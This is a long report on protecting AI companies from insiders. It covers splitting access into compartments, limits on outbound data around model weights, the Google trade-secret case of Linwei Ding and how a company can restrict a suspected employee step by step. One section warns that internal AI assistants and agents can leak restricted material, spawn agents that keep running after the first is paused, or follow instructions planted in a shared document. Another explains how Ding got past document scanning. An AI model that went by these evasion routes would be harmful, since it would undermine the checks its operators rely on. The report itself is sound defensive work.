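OpenAI's practice of dividing access by project became public in July 2025. Employees could open only projects they had specific clearance for, a practice known as "information tenting", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which relays the Financial Times. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, people working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI said its security changes were part of a broader investment, not a response to a specific incident.

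The Reuters report of November 2026, carried by NDTV, describes OpenAI as a much more open company. The five people familiar with its practices who described the monorepo also said the company had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for storing code, and Slack, a chat service. One of them and OpenAI itself said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

Both accounts can be true, because a company can put tents around a few projects while leaving the rest of its code in a shared repository. OpenAI says it keeps the weights and much of its most sensitive work outside the monorepo. But the five people said the monorepo also revealed details of sensitive projects. They are anonymous, and they describe much of this in the past tense. If the code for a tented project was in the monorepo, rules about who could discuss the project would have done little to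 protect it from anyone who could read the code, including the outside researchers who say they reached the monorepo in July 2026.

People who spoke to Reuters said that the outsider who hacked into OpenAI in 2023 took details about GPT-4, then the company's leading model. OpenAI said that the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If both statements are right, details about GPT-4 were in channels that every employee could read.

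Changing this afterwards takes a lot of labour. One person told Reuters that in August 2026 a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure.

### Two hundred projects

Suppose a company has 500 engineers and 200 projects. If every engineer can read a single repository containing all the code, misuse of any one account could expose all 200 projects. The company then divides the code into 20 compartments of 10 projects each. An ordinary engineer belongs to 1.5 compartments on average, which contain 15 projects. A platform engineer, who maintains the systems that everybody's code runs on, serves all 20 compartments.

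- Ordinary engineer: 1.5 × 10 = 15 projects
- Platform engineer: 20 × 10 = 200 projects

An ordinary engineer's account now reaches 92.5 percent fewer projects than before, but a platform engineer's account still reaches every project, so it is as dangerous as before. If 20 of the 500 engineers work on the platform, the average account reaches about 22 projects, and each project is open to 56 people (36 ordinary engineers and 20 platform engineers) instead of 500.

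Leaving only 20 people with access to everything greatly reduces the risk from chance compromises, such as an engineer falling for a deceptive email. It helps much less against an attacker who chooses his target, because he will go for one of those 20.

The benefit also shrinks over time unless the company removes people from old compartments. An ordinary engineer who joins one new compartment a year and leaves none will belong to 5.5 after four years and can reach 55 projects. The number of projects she can reach also doesn't measure their value. If one of her 15 projects is the method for training the company's next model, keeping her out of the other 185 does little to limit the damage if she leaks it.

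### Staff who serve every compartment

A company can limit what platform engineers can read without stopping them from doing their jobs. At the fourth level described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the operating system keeps even privileged users in one compartment out of another's files. A platform engineer without the keys could still move, back up and delete the encrypted files, so she could do less damage through theft but not through sabotage. Encryption helps less when a training run fails at night, because whoever repairs it will probably need to see the code.

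The company could also split the platform team into four groups that serve five compartments each. Each platform engineer would have access to 50 projects instead of 200. But each group would have only five people to share the night shifts, and the groups might maintain four slightly different versions of the same system.

A third approach is to give platform engineers no permanent access to the contents of any compartment. When something breaks, the engineer on duty gets access to that compartment for a few hours, with a second person's approval if the material is sensitive enough. If there is no time to find a second person, she uses break-glass access, which the system grants immediately and logs for later review. This is the most practical arrangement for most companies, but it works only if emergencies are rare, because an engineer who uses break-glass access every day effectively has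 permanent access.

The people who administer the permission system could add themselves to any compartment. RAND includes code and settings that affect security among the sensitive assets its restrictions cover. If the company requires two people to approve any change to its access lists, no single administrator can admit herself, though two who cooperate still can. The company cannot eliminate this risk, so it should at least know who its administrators are.

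### Research that crosses teams

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate their levels with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who selects training data. She needs to know how the efficiency of another team's secret training recipe depends on the data mix. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop.

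At the second level, her manager asks the head of the other team, who sends a summary that answers her question. At the third level, a member of the recipe's compartment writes the summary and the compartment's owner approves it. The summary then goes through a logged channel, which raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before. The fourth level adds a second approval and a hidden marker that identifies her copy if it leaks. At the fifth level, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and two people together hand her the summary on a physical storage device.

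The biggest gain comes early, with little disruption. Once Dr. Chen receives a summary instead of the recipe, anyone who takes over her account gets only the summary. But her case is easy, because she knows exactly what to ask and someone else can answer it in a page. Researchers often don't know which detail of a colleague's work will matter until they have read it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that their strictest rule, under which people in the most sensitive compartments may belong to only one, is particularly hard to apply in AI research because people often need to combine ideas from several areas. Thiergart went further in her talk and said that compartments as extreme as those in most US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

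If a summary cannot answer a question, the two teams could open a small temporary compartment that contains only the material they need for the joint work and closes on a fixed date. Members would still remember what they had read after it closed, so the company should keep the membership list short from the start. Research directors are the hardest people to fit into any such scheme. In the invented company, a director who advises 12 of the 20 compartments has access to 120 projects, and after a year of meetings she will know the important parts of most of them without opening a file.

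### Assistants that search everything

When access to material was badly divided, the difficulty of finding it used to provide some protection. OpenAI's monorepo was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers, according to the Reuters report carried by NDTV, but AI agents can now sift through that much code. A company's own AI assistants also make material easier for employees to find. An engineer who once needed to know a project's name and folder can now ask a question in plain English.

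These assistants can undo a company's divisions in two ways. One is by having more access than the person who uses them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with broad access to a company's code might show people material from compartments they don't belong to. In the invented company, an assistant that reads all 200 projects and answers anyone would raise an ordinary engineer's blast radius from 15 projects back to 200. To prevent this, the company has to check each document against the engineer's permissions before the model reads it. Checking the answer instead is much less reliable, because a model that has read a secret document can paraphrase it.

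An assistant can also expose confidential documents while following every permission correctly, because many permissions are wrong. Suppose that 30 of the 185 projects outside the engineer's compartments have a design document that somebody once shared with the whole company by mistake. She could always have opened them, but she didn't know they existed. With an assistant, she might find all 30 in an afternoon. The company has to correct the permissions, since better software would still follow them. To find the mistakes, it could sign in as an ordinary employee and ask the assistant about the company's most secret projects.

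Documents that are harmless on their own can also reveal something sensitive when combined. In the recorder case, it is unclear from the Reuters account whether the AI tool the engineer allegedly used showed him anything about executives' travel that he could not have opened himself. If it did not, compartments would have stopped him only if the company had thought to put travel plans in a restricted compartment.

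Access is harder to divide when a company trains an internal model on restricted documents, because the company cannot separate what the model has learned according to each user's permissions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list controlling the use of such material as training data among the measures for their second level. Training a separate model for each sensitive compartment would avoid the problem but cost more.

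An assistant can also give access to material the officer restricted on Friday evening. Many search tools work from an index, which holds a copy of each document's text and a list of who may read it. If the company updates that list only overnight, someone using the engineer's account could still ask the assistant about the training repository for hours after the officer closed it. The officer needs to be able to cut off the account's access to the assistant when he closes the repository.

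## Controlling what leaves the company's systems

If the duty officer blocks the engineer's account from the training repository on Friday evening, he stops it from copying more files but does nothing about the files it has already copied. Those files may still be on her company laptop. If they are, the company's egress controls determine whether they can leave its systems. These controls also work against intruders.

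### Ways to limit outbound data

The strictest rule is to deny internet access by default, so a server cannot connect to anything outside the company until somebody approves the connection. The common alternative is to block only a list of known bad sites, which a thief can get around by using a site that isn't on the list.

Together, the approvals form a list of permitted destinations. A training server, for example, might be allowed only to fetch software from two public libraries and send error reports to one supplier. The list does not stop secrets from being sent to a permitted destination. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released the Claude Code source on a public site for developers. The company presumably uses that site on purpose, so a list of destinations would probably have allowed the release.

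Private accounts on permitted services cause a similar problem. If a company stores its files with a large cloud provider, a simple filter treats an engineer's uploads to the company's account and to her own account the same way, because both go to the same provider. To tell them apart, the company has to check which account receives the file.

A rate limit caps how fast data may leave, or how much may leave in a day or a month, regardless of what the data is.

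Data loss prevention software scans the content of outgoing files and messages for signs of sensitive material, such as a confidentiality label, a passage that matches a known document or a string of characters that looks like a password. It can stop a small secret on its way to a permitted destination, which limits on transfer size and destination cannot. But it may also hold up a harmless file that mentions a project's name, and miss a secret that somebody has reworded. It cannot read encrypted files either. A company can block those, but this would also stop staff from sending files they had encrypted for legitimate reasons.

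All of these controls work on network traffic, so they miss files copied to a USB drive. A company can switch off removable storage on the laptops it manages, or allow only drives it has issued. It can't do this on employees' own computers, which is one reason to keep sensitive files off them.

### Why weights are easier to hold than ideas

Rate limits work best when the data worth stealing is much larger than anything the company normally sends out. Copying the two terabytes of weights in the trillion-parameter model discussed earlier takes about 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, which is 100 times slower, it takes about 18.5 days. A 10-kilobyte design note, three or four pages of plain text, takes well under a second at either speed.

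| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, two bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| The same weights, compressed to half a byte | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| A training repository (invented size) | 5 gigabytes | 40 seconds | 67 minutes |
| 1,000 documents of one megabyte each | 1 gigabyte | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
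| A design note | 10 kilobytes | 0.08 milliseconds | 8 milliseconds |

Over the slower connection, a thief who started copying the weights at 6 p.m. on Friday would have 14 percent of them by 9 a.m. on Monday. If he had compressed them first, he would have 57 percent, so the company should base its limit on the compressed size.

The company can also limit outbound traffic based on how long it needs to notice a theft. For the full weights to take at least a week to leave, the limit would have to be about 26 megabits per second, or 6.6 megabits per second for the compressed version. Either limit is workable for a server that mostly does calculations. For the design note to take a week, the limit would have to be one bit every seven or eight seconds, which is too slow for anyone to send email. RAND's example of a strict quota, one gigabyte per researcher per month, would still let each researcher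 send 100,000 such notes a month.

A limit on outgoing traffic that protects the weights is harder to set on servers that answer customers, because they have to send out a lot of text. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers a second of two kilobytes each. That is 160 megabits per second, enough to carry the full weights in 28 hours. If the company sets the limit 10 percent higher and customers' answers still take up the normal 160 megabits, a thief has 16 megabits per second left and needs more than 11 days. He can go faster if he can replace some of the customers' answers with his own data, so the company should also watch for answers that fail to arrive.

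The limit also has to apply to data leaving the machines that store the weights. If it applies only where the company's network meets the internet, a thief can first move the weights to a less protected internal machine, then take them out from there in small pieces or on a drive. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers' laptops at AI companies still sometimes held copies of the weights, and one such laptop makes a limit on the servers almost pointless.

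### Anthropic's limits around its weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "egress bandwidth controls" that restrict the flow of data out of the secure computing environments holding the company's model weights. Security systems can block unusually heavy traffic from these environments. Anthropic introduced the controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. It adopted the standard as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it.

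Anthropic described its limits on outbound traffic as more unusual and experimental than the rest of its programme, which had gained more than 100 new controls. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before somebody noticed, so they were not yet that low in May 2025. The report doesn't give the speed of the limit or any test results. It does say, and this seems believable, that the work helped Anthropic's detection and response teams, because the company had to find out what was leaving its systems and why before it could restrict the traffic. Anthropic also said that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

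Several other measures protect the same files. An employee who needs the weights must sign in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Company devices run only programs on an approved list, which stops simpler malware. Some changes to the most sensitive code need extra review, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically so others can check who made them. Anthropic said 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or closely related roles.

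The standard is less reassuring about insiders. Anthropic listed its own employees among the attackers it meant to be "highly protected" against, but a footnote limits this to "basic" insiders, who have no permanent or temporary access to systems that process the weights. The standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has permanent access or can request temporary access, as well as insiders whom a state has recruited or coerced.

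Whether an insider counts as "sophisticated" here depends on access, not skill. A researcher who is allowed to request use of the weights qualifies even with poor technical skills, while an expert hacker in the sales department counts as basic. The engineer in the Friday case maintains training code, so she probably counts as sophisticated. Under the standard, Anthropic therefore did not claim to be protected against the employees who could take the weights most easily, though the bandwidth limit and the second approval apply to them as well. Anthropic said in its announcement that it would keep improving its protections against more sophisticated insiders.

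All of this describes the company in May 2025, under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require. The ASL-3 security standard also covered only model weights. A bandwidth limit around the servers that hold them would not slow down somebody copying text from a chat channel, and Cathedral Systems said it got into one in October 2026.

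### OpenAI's offline systems

OpenAI's approach, as the Financial Times described it in July 2025, relies more on restricting which systems can connect to the internet than on limiting connection speed. The company keeps internal systems offline unless they receive explicit approval for internet access, according to The Decoder. The aim is to stop weights from leaking.

The value of such a policy depends on its exceptions, and the published account doesn't cover how many systems have approval, who grants it or whether it expires. Researchers need outside software and data, so exceptions tend to multiply. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses in its own controls among its next steps.

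OpenAI tightened its security after accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to develop its own. DeepSeek has not commented, according to The Decoder. The method, distillation, is training one model on another's answers. Keeping internal systems offline would not prevent distillation, because the answers leave through the product OpenAI sells.

Controls on outgoing data don't stop an intruder who signs in as an employee. Anyone working remotely has to see files on a screen, so the company must let the contents reach that screen. Against such an intruder, the company has to rely on segmentation and monitoring.

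### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. His case is the best public record of how egress controls perform against an insider at a company that builds AI, though he took documents, not model weights. Most of the dates come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The verdict supports the indictment's main allegations but does not confirm every detail.

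Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the chips, the machines and the software that joins thousands of chips into one system for training AI models. Between May 21, 2022, and May 2, 2023, he periodically uploaded such material to a personal Google Cloud account, more than 1,000 files in all.

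Google had most of the usual defences. Its data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers. The company also identified every device before letting it onto the network, required a second proof of identity at sign-in, and limited the most sensitive documents to staff whose work related to them. That limit did not keep Ding out, because his work related to those documents.

He got past the scanning by copying the documents' contents into a note-taking program on his company laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading those. Prosecutors say this helped him avoid detection but don't explain why. One likely reason is that the new files lacked the labels or other features that scanners use to recognise protected documents. Uploading to a private Google Cloud account may also have helped, since Google's own staff use that service all day.

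A rate limit would not have caught him, because a thousand files over 346 days is only about three a day. Even a connection limited to 10 megabits per second could carry all of them in about 13 minutes, assuming a megabyte per file, which is a guess.

Published counts of what he took vary. The first indictment, in March 2024, alleged that he took more than 500 files, and the 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000. The evidence at trial covered over 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), citing Reuters, reports a total of about 14,000 pages of technical information.

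Meanwhile, in June 2022, the head of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered him a job as chief technology officer. He spent almost five months in China from October 2022 and joined meetings with Rongshu's investors there. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing AI data centres. According to the indictment, he did not tell Google about either company.

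### Three weeks in December

Google first noticed something in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. The indictment gives this sequence of events:

| Date | Ding | Google and the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2023 | Uploads files to the second account while in China | |
| December 8 | Says he wanted evidence of his work and does not plan to leave; signs a statement that he has deleted all copies | Google questions him about the upload |
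| December 14 | Books a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7 | |
| December 26 | Resigns by email, with January 5 as his last day | |
| About December 29 | | Google learns that he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing; it suspends his network access, locks his laptop remotely and finds the earlier uploads |
| January 4, 2024 | | Google's security staff collect his laptop and mobile device from his home |
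| January 6 | | The FBI searches his home |
| January 13 | | The FBI executes a warrant for the contents of both personal accounts |

The uploads of 2022 and 2023 had therefore gone unnoticed for up to 19 months. Google's logs had recorded them all along, but Google found them only when the December upload gave it a reason to search his network history.

Google acted quickly at first, questioning Ding within six days of that upload. The indictment records no limit on his access for the next three weeks, so Google seems to have then treated the matter as closed, or at least not urgent. His explanation was plausible, since people do keep samples of their work, but his signature did not prove that his statement was true. Searching his earlier uploads on December 8 would have taken an analyst perhaps a day and would probably have turned up the same thousand files.

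Cutting off his network access that day would have had limited effect, because the stolen material was already in his private account. According to the Justice Department, he downloaded it to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after Google had questioned him. By then it had been in the account for at least seven months. The account was on Google's own cloud, but it was private, and the FBI used a warrant to search it.

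Google also had software that might have exposed Ding's travels. It would alert the security team if an employee's account connected from one place while the employee's badge opened a door in another. On December 4, 6 and 8, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the US while Ding was in China. Ding signed the statement on December 8. Prosecutors describe no such alert in his case. Google's investigators discovered from camera footage, on about December 29, that the colleague had scanned the badge.

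### The verdict and what followed

On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets. "You can be a bad employee," one of them told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The defence also said that a large number of Google's employees and contractors had access to many of the documents. The jury did not accept this argument, but any company that shares its secrets widely among its staff should expect to face it.

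On August 20, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The seven convictions for theft of trade secrets stand.

On September 1 the judge sentenced Linwei Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports $2,500. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low, as NDTV Profit's *Who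 Is Linwei Ding?* reports, and the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, and he is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The judge's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. In his August ruling, he found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. If the earlier description is right, that is more worrying for security teams, because Google took 19 months to discover a feeble theft, and a more careful thief might not have made the December upload.

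One case can't show how often egress controls fail. If Google's software stopped other insiders at their first upload, they probably would not have ended up in federal court.

### Memory, speech and cameras

Egress controls apply only to data on systems the company manages, not to what an engineer remembers, says to a friend or photographs with her own phone. A photograph of a screen leaves no trace in the network logs beyond the entry for opening the document, which she may do every day. A recording of a meeting, like the one prosecutors say an OpenAI engineer tried to make with a hidden device, may capture ideas that nobody has written down.

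How serious this gap is depends on the asset. At five kilobytes to a page, the weights of the trillion-parameter model would fill 400 million pages, so a company need not worry about anyone memorising or photographing them. Someone could photograph a chip specification of several hundred pages, though it is too long to memorise. An employee might be able to pass on the main idea of a new training method in one sentence of conversation.

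Ding's case involved both remembered knowledge and copied files. He circulated a document at Zhisuan claiming experience with Google's large computing platform and adding, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Some of that experience was in his head after more than four years at Google, and no laptop setting could have stopped him from taking it with him. But he also copied a thousand files, so he apparently did not think his memory was enough. Blocking the copying would have made his plan harder, though perhaps not impossible.

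A company can ban phones from some rooms and search for recording devices, but these measures are unpleasant to work under and can't cover homes or restaurants. If an idea can be explained briefly, limiting it to a small group of people is more useful.

### Tightening the limits for one person or one data store

A company that can set outbound limits separately for each account, device and data store can tighten some of them without shutting everything down. Google already did something like this. According to the indictment, it automatically limited the network access of employees who travelled to certain countries, including China, North Korea and Iran. The rule evidently had gaps, because Ding made his December upload from China.

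On Friday evening, the officer could move the engineer's account and laptop into a restricted group that he had already prepared. Members of the group can upload files only to the company's own systems. Their laptops block USB storage, and the mail system holds their attachments to outside addresses until an analyst has looked at them. The engineer can still read her email, write code and talk to colleagues. If she is innocent and isn't sending anything out, she may not notice the restrictions until Monday.

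He should not rely on a lower transfer speed to protect the code, because even at one megabit per second the five-gigabyte repository would be copied out in about 11 hours, by early Saturday morning. To protect files of that size, he has to control where they can be sent.

The restriction must also stop transfers already in progress. Some network equipment checks its rules only when a connection opens, so an upload that began at 5:55 p.m. could continue for hours after the officer changed the rules, unless he also breaks existing connections. He also has to find the programs that the engineer started earlier, since some may run under separate accounts and keep their old permissions.

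The officer can instead limit a data store, leaving the engineer's account as it is and restricting outbound traffic for all users from the servers that hold the training repository or the weights. This also stops an intruder who has switched to a second stolen account. It gives a guilty engineer less warning than a limit on her account would, because it applies to everyone and could look like routine maintenance.

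The cost of blocking outbound copies falls on everyone who uses the repository, whether or not the engineer is guilty. Suppose 40 people use the repository over a weekend and the block costs each of them $300 in lost time, or $12,000 in total. Suppose too that the officer thinks there is a 1% chance that an intruder has a second account and would use it to take files worth $2 million. The block then prevents an average loss of $20,000, so it is worth imposing, though not by much. If the chance were 0.5%, the block would prevent an average loss of only $10,000, and he should limit only the engineer's account.

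If the officer completely cuts off the servers that hold the weights, customers lose the product, and a scheduled backup or a copy to a second data centre may fail. He therefore needs a list, made in advance, of the connections that must stay open and the normal volume of traffic on each. He can then close the other connections and cap the listed ones just above their normal volume.

A temporary limit should expire after a day or two unless the review group renews it, since otherwise it may outlast the suspicion by months. Staff need someone they can call on weekends who can check and approve an urgent transfer. The company should test the procedure on an ordinary workday, using a volunteer's account and a data store that nobody urgently needs, to find any connections missing from the list.

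## Restricting a suspected employee in stages

By Saturday morning, the duty officer has blocked the engineer's account from the training repository and the model weights, and has moved her laptop to the group with tighter outbound limits. She can still use everything else. An analyst then finds that her account also opened several design documents belonging to another team. The officer has to decide what to restrict next and how much of it the engineer will notice.

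Staged restriction means removing a suspect's access in steps, starting with the most sensitive, before any full suspension. It is easy to confuse with four other measures, and a company may use several of them in the same case.

| Measure | Her access | Her job | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert observation | Unchanged, but somebody watches how she uses it | Unchanged | To learn what she is doing |
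| Staged restriction | Shrinks step by step | Mostly unchanged at first | To limit damage during the investigation |
| Paid leave | Unchanged, unless security staff close it separately | She stays at home on full pay | To keep her away from the work and the office |
| Suspension | Closed all at once, but easy to restore | She remains an employee but may not work | To stop anything she could do through her accounts |
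| Dismissal | Closed for good | Over | To end the relationship |

Putting the engineer on paid leave does not disable her accounts. If human resources sends her home without telling security, she will still have a working company laptop. Dismissal is hard to reverse and can hinder the investigation, because a former employee can decline an interview that the employer could normally require an employee to attend.

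### The order of the steps

The company should first remove the access that could do the most harm and that an innocent engineer would miss least. At an AI company, that usually means access to the model weights and production credentials, the passwords and keys that let someone change the systems customers use. Misuse of either could do permanent damage within hours or even minutes, and few engineers need them over a weekend. The officer should also remove any power to delete backups or logs, and any right to change permissions, which the suspected engineer could use to restore her own access.

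The company next removes her access to sensitive repositories, beginning with those she doesn't need for her current work. She may never notice that change, but she will notice when she loses access to her own team's code, because her next attempt to fetch a colleague's changes will fail.

The officer then limits bulk export, meaning large downloads, uploads to outside addresses and copying to USB drives. Export limits usually come after repository restrictions because closing a repository to an account protects it almost completely, while a determined person can often get around a limit on transfers. On this Friday, however, the export limit should come first because her account had already copied much of the repository. Closing the repository would protect mainly what she had not yet taken, and only the export limit could keep the copy from leaving her laptop.

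The officer should cut off the employee's access to her remaining systems and to the building at the same moment, and somebody should collect her laptop then too. If her accounts stop working first while she is in the office, she can use a colleague's unlocked computer. If her badge stops working first, she learns at the door that the company suspects her and can still log in from her laptop outside.

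The company restricts email, the calendar and other routine tools last. They let the company reach her and let her answer questions, and losing them would cut an innocent engineer off from her colleagues and her payslips. But email can carry files out, and outsiders have reached details of models in chat channels at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The tighter outbound limits already cover her attachments, and the officer can also remove her from sensitive channels while still letting her send and receive ordinary messages.

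This order is meant for a suspect who is after files. If the company suspects eavesdropping, access to the calendar and the building is much more dangerous than access to the code.

### Programs that keep running

The officer also needs a list of the programs the engineer started earlier, including any that run under separate accounts, and someone who understands them. A colleague should take over any legitimate training run. If a script is copying files to an unfamiliar address, the officer should record what it is doing and then stop it.

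Access keys are long strings of characters that let a program sign in without a password. Changing the engineer's password usually doesn't disable her keys, so the officer has to cancel them one at a time. Some keys are shared by a whole team, and the engineer may remember one or have saved a copy. The company then has to replace that key everywhere it is used, which can break any program that still uses the old one. A browser that is already signed in can also keep its access for hours unless the officer ends the session.

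An AI agent that a suspected engineer started on Friday may hold her permissions, use its own keys and start other agents for parts of the task. Pausing the first agent does not always pause the others. She may also have scheduled another agent to start on Sunday night, or may be able to direct a colleague's agent by editing a shared document it reads for instructions. If the company gives each agent a separate identity tied to the person who started it, it can find all of her agents with one search and stop them. Otherwise, it has to look for them in the logs.

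### Handing over her work

At each step, a named colleague should take over the work the engineer can no longer do. If she is on call for a training run, someone else needs the instructions and temporary access before she loses hers. If changes to certain code require her approval, the permission system needs another approver so that the team can keep making those changes.

Handing over a suspected employee's work can reveal the investigation. Colleagues will ask why she has left the rota, and one of them may call her. They need to know only that she is unavailable and who is covering. Inventing an illness or a family emergency would be a mistake, because she may be innocent and will hear about the lie when she comes back.

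A planned absence makes it easier to restrict a suspected employee's access. An employee about to start a long holiday or parental leave doesn't need production credentials while she is away, so the company can disable them without suggesting that anything is wrong. This works best if the company does the same for everyone who goes on leave.

### Narrowing access quietly or cutting it at once

People who favour narrowing access quietly can argue as follows:

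1. A suspect who doesn't know that anyone suspects her will go on behaving as before.
2. Her behaviour will show the company things it doesn't know, such as where the files went or who is helping her.
3. The company has already closed the access that could do the most harm, so waiting costs little.
4. If she is innocent, the company can clear her without her colleagues hearing about it.

The argument for restricting a suspected employee in stages depends heavily on her not noticing, and she will notice if she can't open something she uses every day. The company can delay this by removing access she rarely uses, or by applying a restriction to her whole team. It also has to guess correctly what she is after, or it may leave the dangerous access open.

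Immediate suspension has a different set of reasons behind it:

1. A person with access can do serious damage within minutes.
2. The company does not know exactly what she wants, so it may leave the wrong thing open.
3. A partial restriction warns her while she still has something to misuse.
4. The company can restore her access on Monday if it was wrong.

The risk of sudden damage is real, if prosecutors are right about the government contractor who deleted a database minutes after his brother's dismissal. But that risk mainly justifies immediately removing the employee's power to delete, which is the first step of a staged restriction. Suspension is also somewhat harder to justify when the company cannot list all of her access, because it may miss a key, and that key is more dangerous once she has learned that she is a suspect. Suspension also damages her trust in the company and her colleagues'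 trust in her, and restoring her accounts on Monday will not repair that.

How long the company should watch a suspect depends on what it loses each day and what it might learn. As an invented example, suppose a guilty engineer's remaining access costs the company $100,000 a day, and watching her has a 30 percent chance of exposing an accomplice or a hidden copy that would otherwise cost $2 million.

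- Expected value of watching: 0.30 × $2 million = $600,000
- Time until losses reach that amount: $600,000 / $100,000 = 6 days

If the company first narrows her access so that the daily loss falls to $20,000, watching her is worthwhile for up to 30 days. Uncertainty about her guilt doesn't change either limit, because the gain and the loss both arise only if she is guilty. The company should stop sooner, though, because it will probably learn the most in the first few days.

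Quietly narrowing a suspected employee's access is the better choice as long as she can no longer destroy anything important and has no reason to think she is under investigation. If the permission system cannot remove her ability to delete without removing the rest of her access, the officer should suspend the whole account. An interview would alert her, so the company should remove her sensitive access before questioning her. Google apparently did not do this with Linwei Ding, who booked a one-way flight to Beijing six days after the company questioned him.

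### What official guidance recommends

The main public guides support parts of both approaches. The CERT insider-threat centre at Carnegie Mellon University has studied insider cases for more than two decades. Its *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (seventh edition, 2022) advises employers to track every account an employee has, block them all when she leaves, and collect the company's equipment before she goes. This resembles the argument for cutting access at once, but it applies to departures, when the employer has already made its decision. For suspicious behaviour before that point, CERT recommends monitoring and an early response.

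CISA leans more towards having its mixed team manage a case over time. Its 2020 guide says a badly handled suspension or dismissal can increase the danger.

NIST's current incident-response guide, the third revision of Special Publication 800-61 (2025), covers all kinds of security incidents. It tells organisations to contain an incident and then remove its cause, but leaves out most of the detail because methods vary widely and change quickly. The previous version, from 2012, is more useful on this question because it lists factors to weigh when choosing how to contain an incident, including the possible damage, the need to preserve evidence and the need to keep services running. It also warns that delaying containment to watch an attacker is dangerous, and advises organisations to consult their lawyers first.

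The CERT and NIST guides don't rank model weights against repositories or email. An AI company therefore has to work out its own order for restricting access, and should do so before it has a suspect.

### The recorder at OpenAI

The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan is a rare public example of an AI company restricting a suspect in stages. Prosecutors accuse Alfozan, an engineer, of hiding the recorder in OpenAI's conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has tried the allegations. Almost everything known about OpenAI's response comes from the company itself.

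Alfozan, a Saudi national, has lived in the United States since 2011 and has been a permanent resident since 2020. He joined OpenAI in July 2025 and, according to his online profiles, was an engineering lead on its platform for AI agents. Prosecutors say he was in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI project in the kingdom. According to CBS News, he agreed but said he would not leave until his stock vested. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reports that he allegedly had contact with the Saudi communications ministry in August and September, and that he asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with that ministry.

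The sequence below combines the prosecutors' allegations with OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | What prosecutors allege about Alfozan | What OpenAI and the FBI did |
|---|---|---|
| September | Records dozens of meetings at OpenAI | |
| September 24–30 | Uses his wife's chatbot account to research building, hiding and encrypting a recorder | |
| About September 28 | Plugs a recorder into the back of a television in the conference room | |
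| September 30 | | A specialist OpenAI team finds the recorder during a sweep; OpenAI contacts the FBI and later adds a camera to the room |
| October 5 | Enters the room and looks behind the television; leaves a bag in another room | The camera films him; security staff open the bag and find his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder |
| No published dates | | OpenAI restricts his access, suspends it, puts him on leave and takes his equipment |
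| October 9 | | FBI agents arrest him and OpenAI dismisses him |
| October 12 | Date of his one-way flight to Riyadh | |

OpenAI said it had limited which systems the accused employee could use and where in the building he could go, cut him off from its network, sent him home on leave and collected his equipment (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). It said it had agreed the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. Daily Pakistan (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted his access "in stages" before suspending it entirely. Neither account identifies which systems he lost first.

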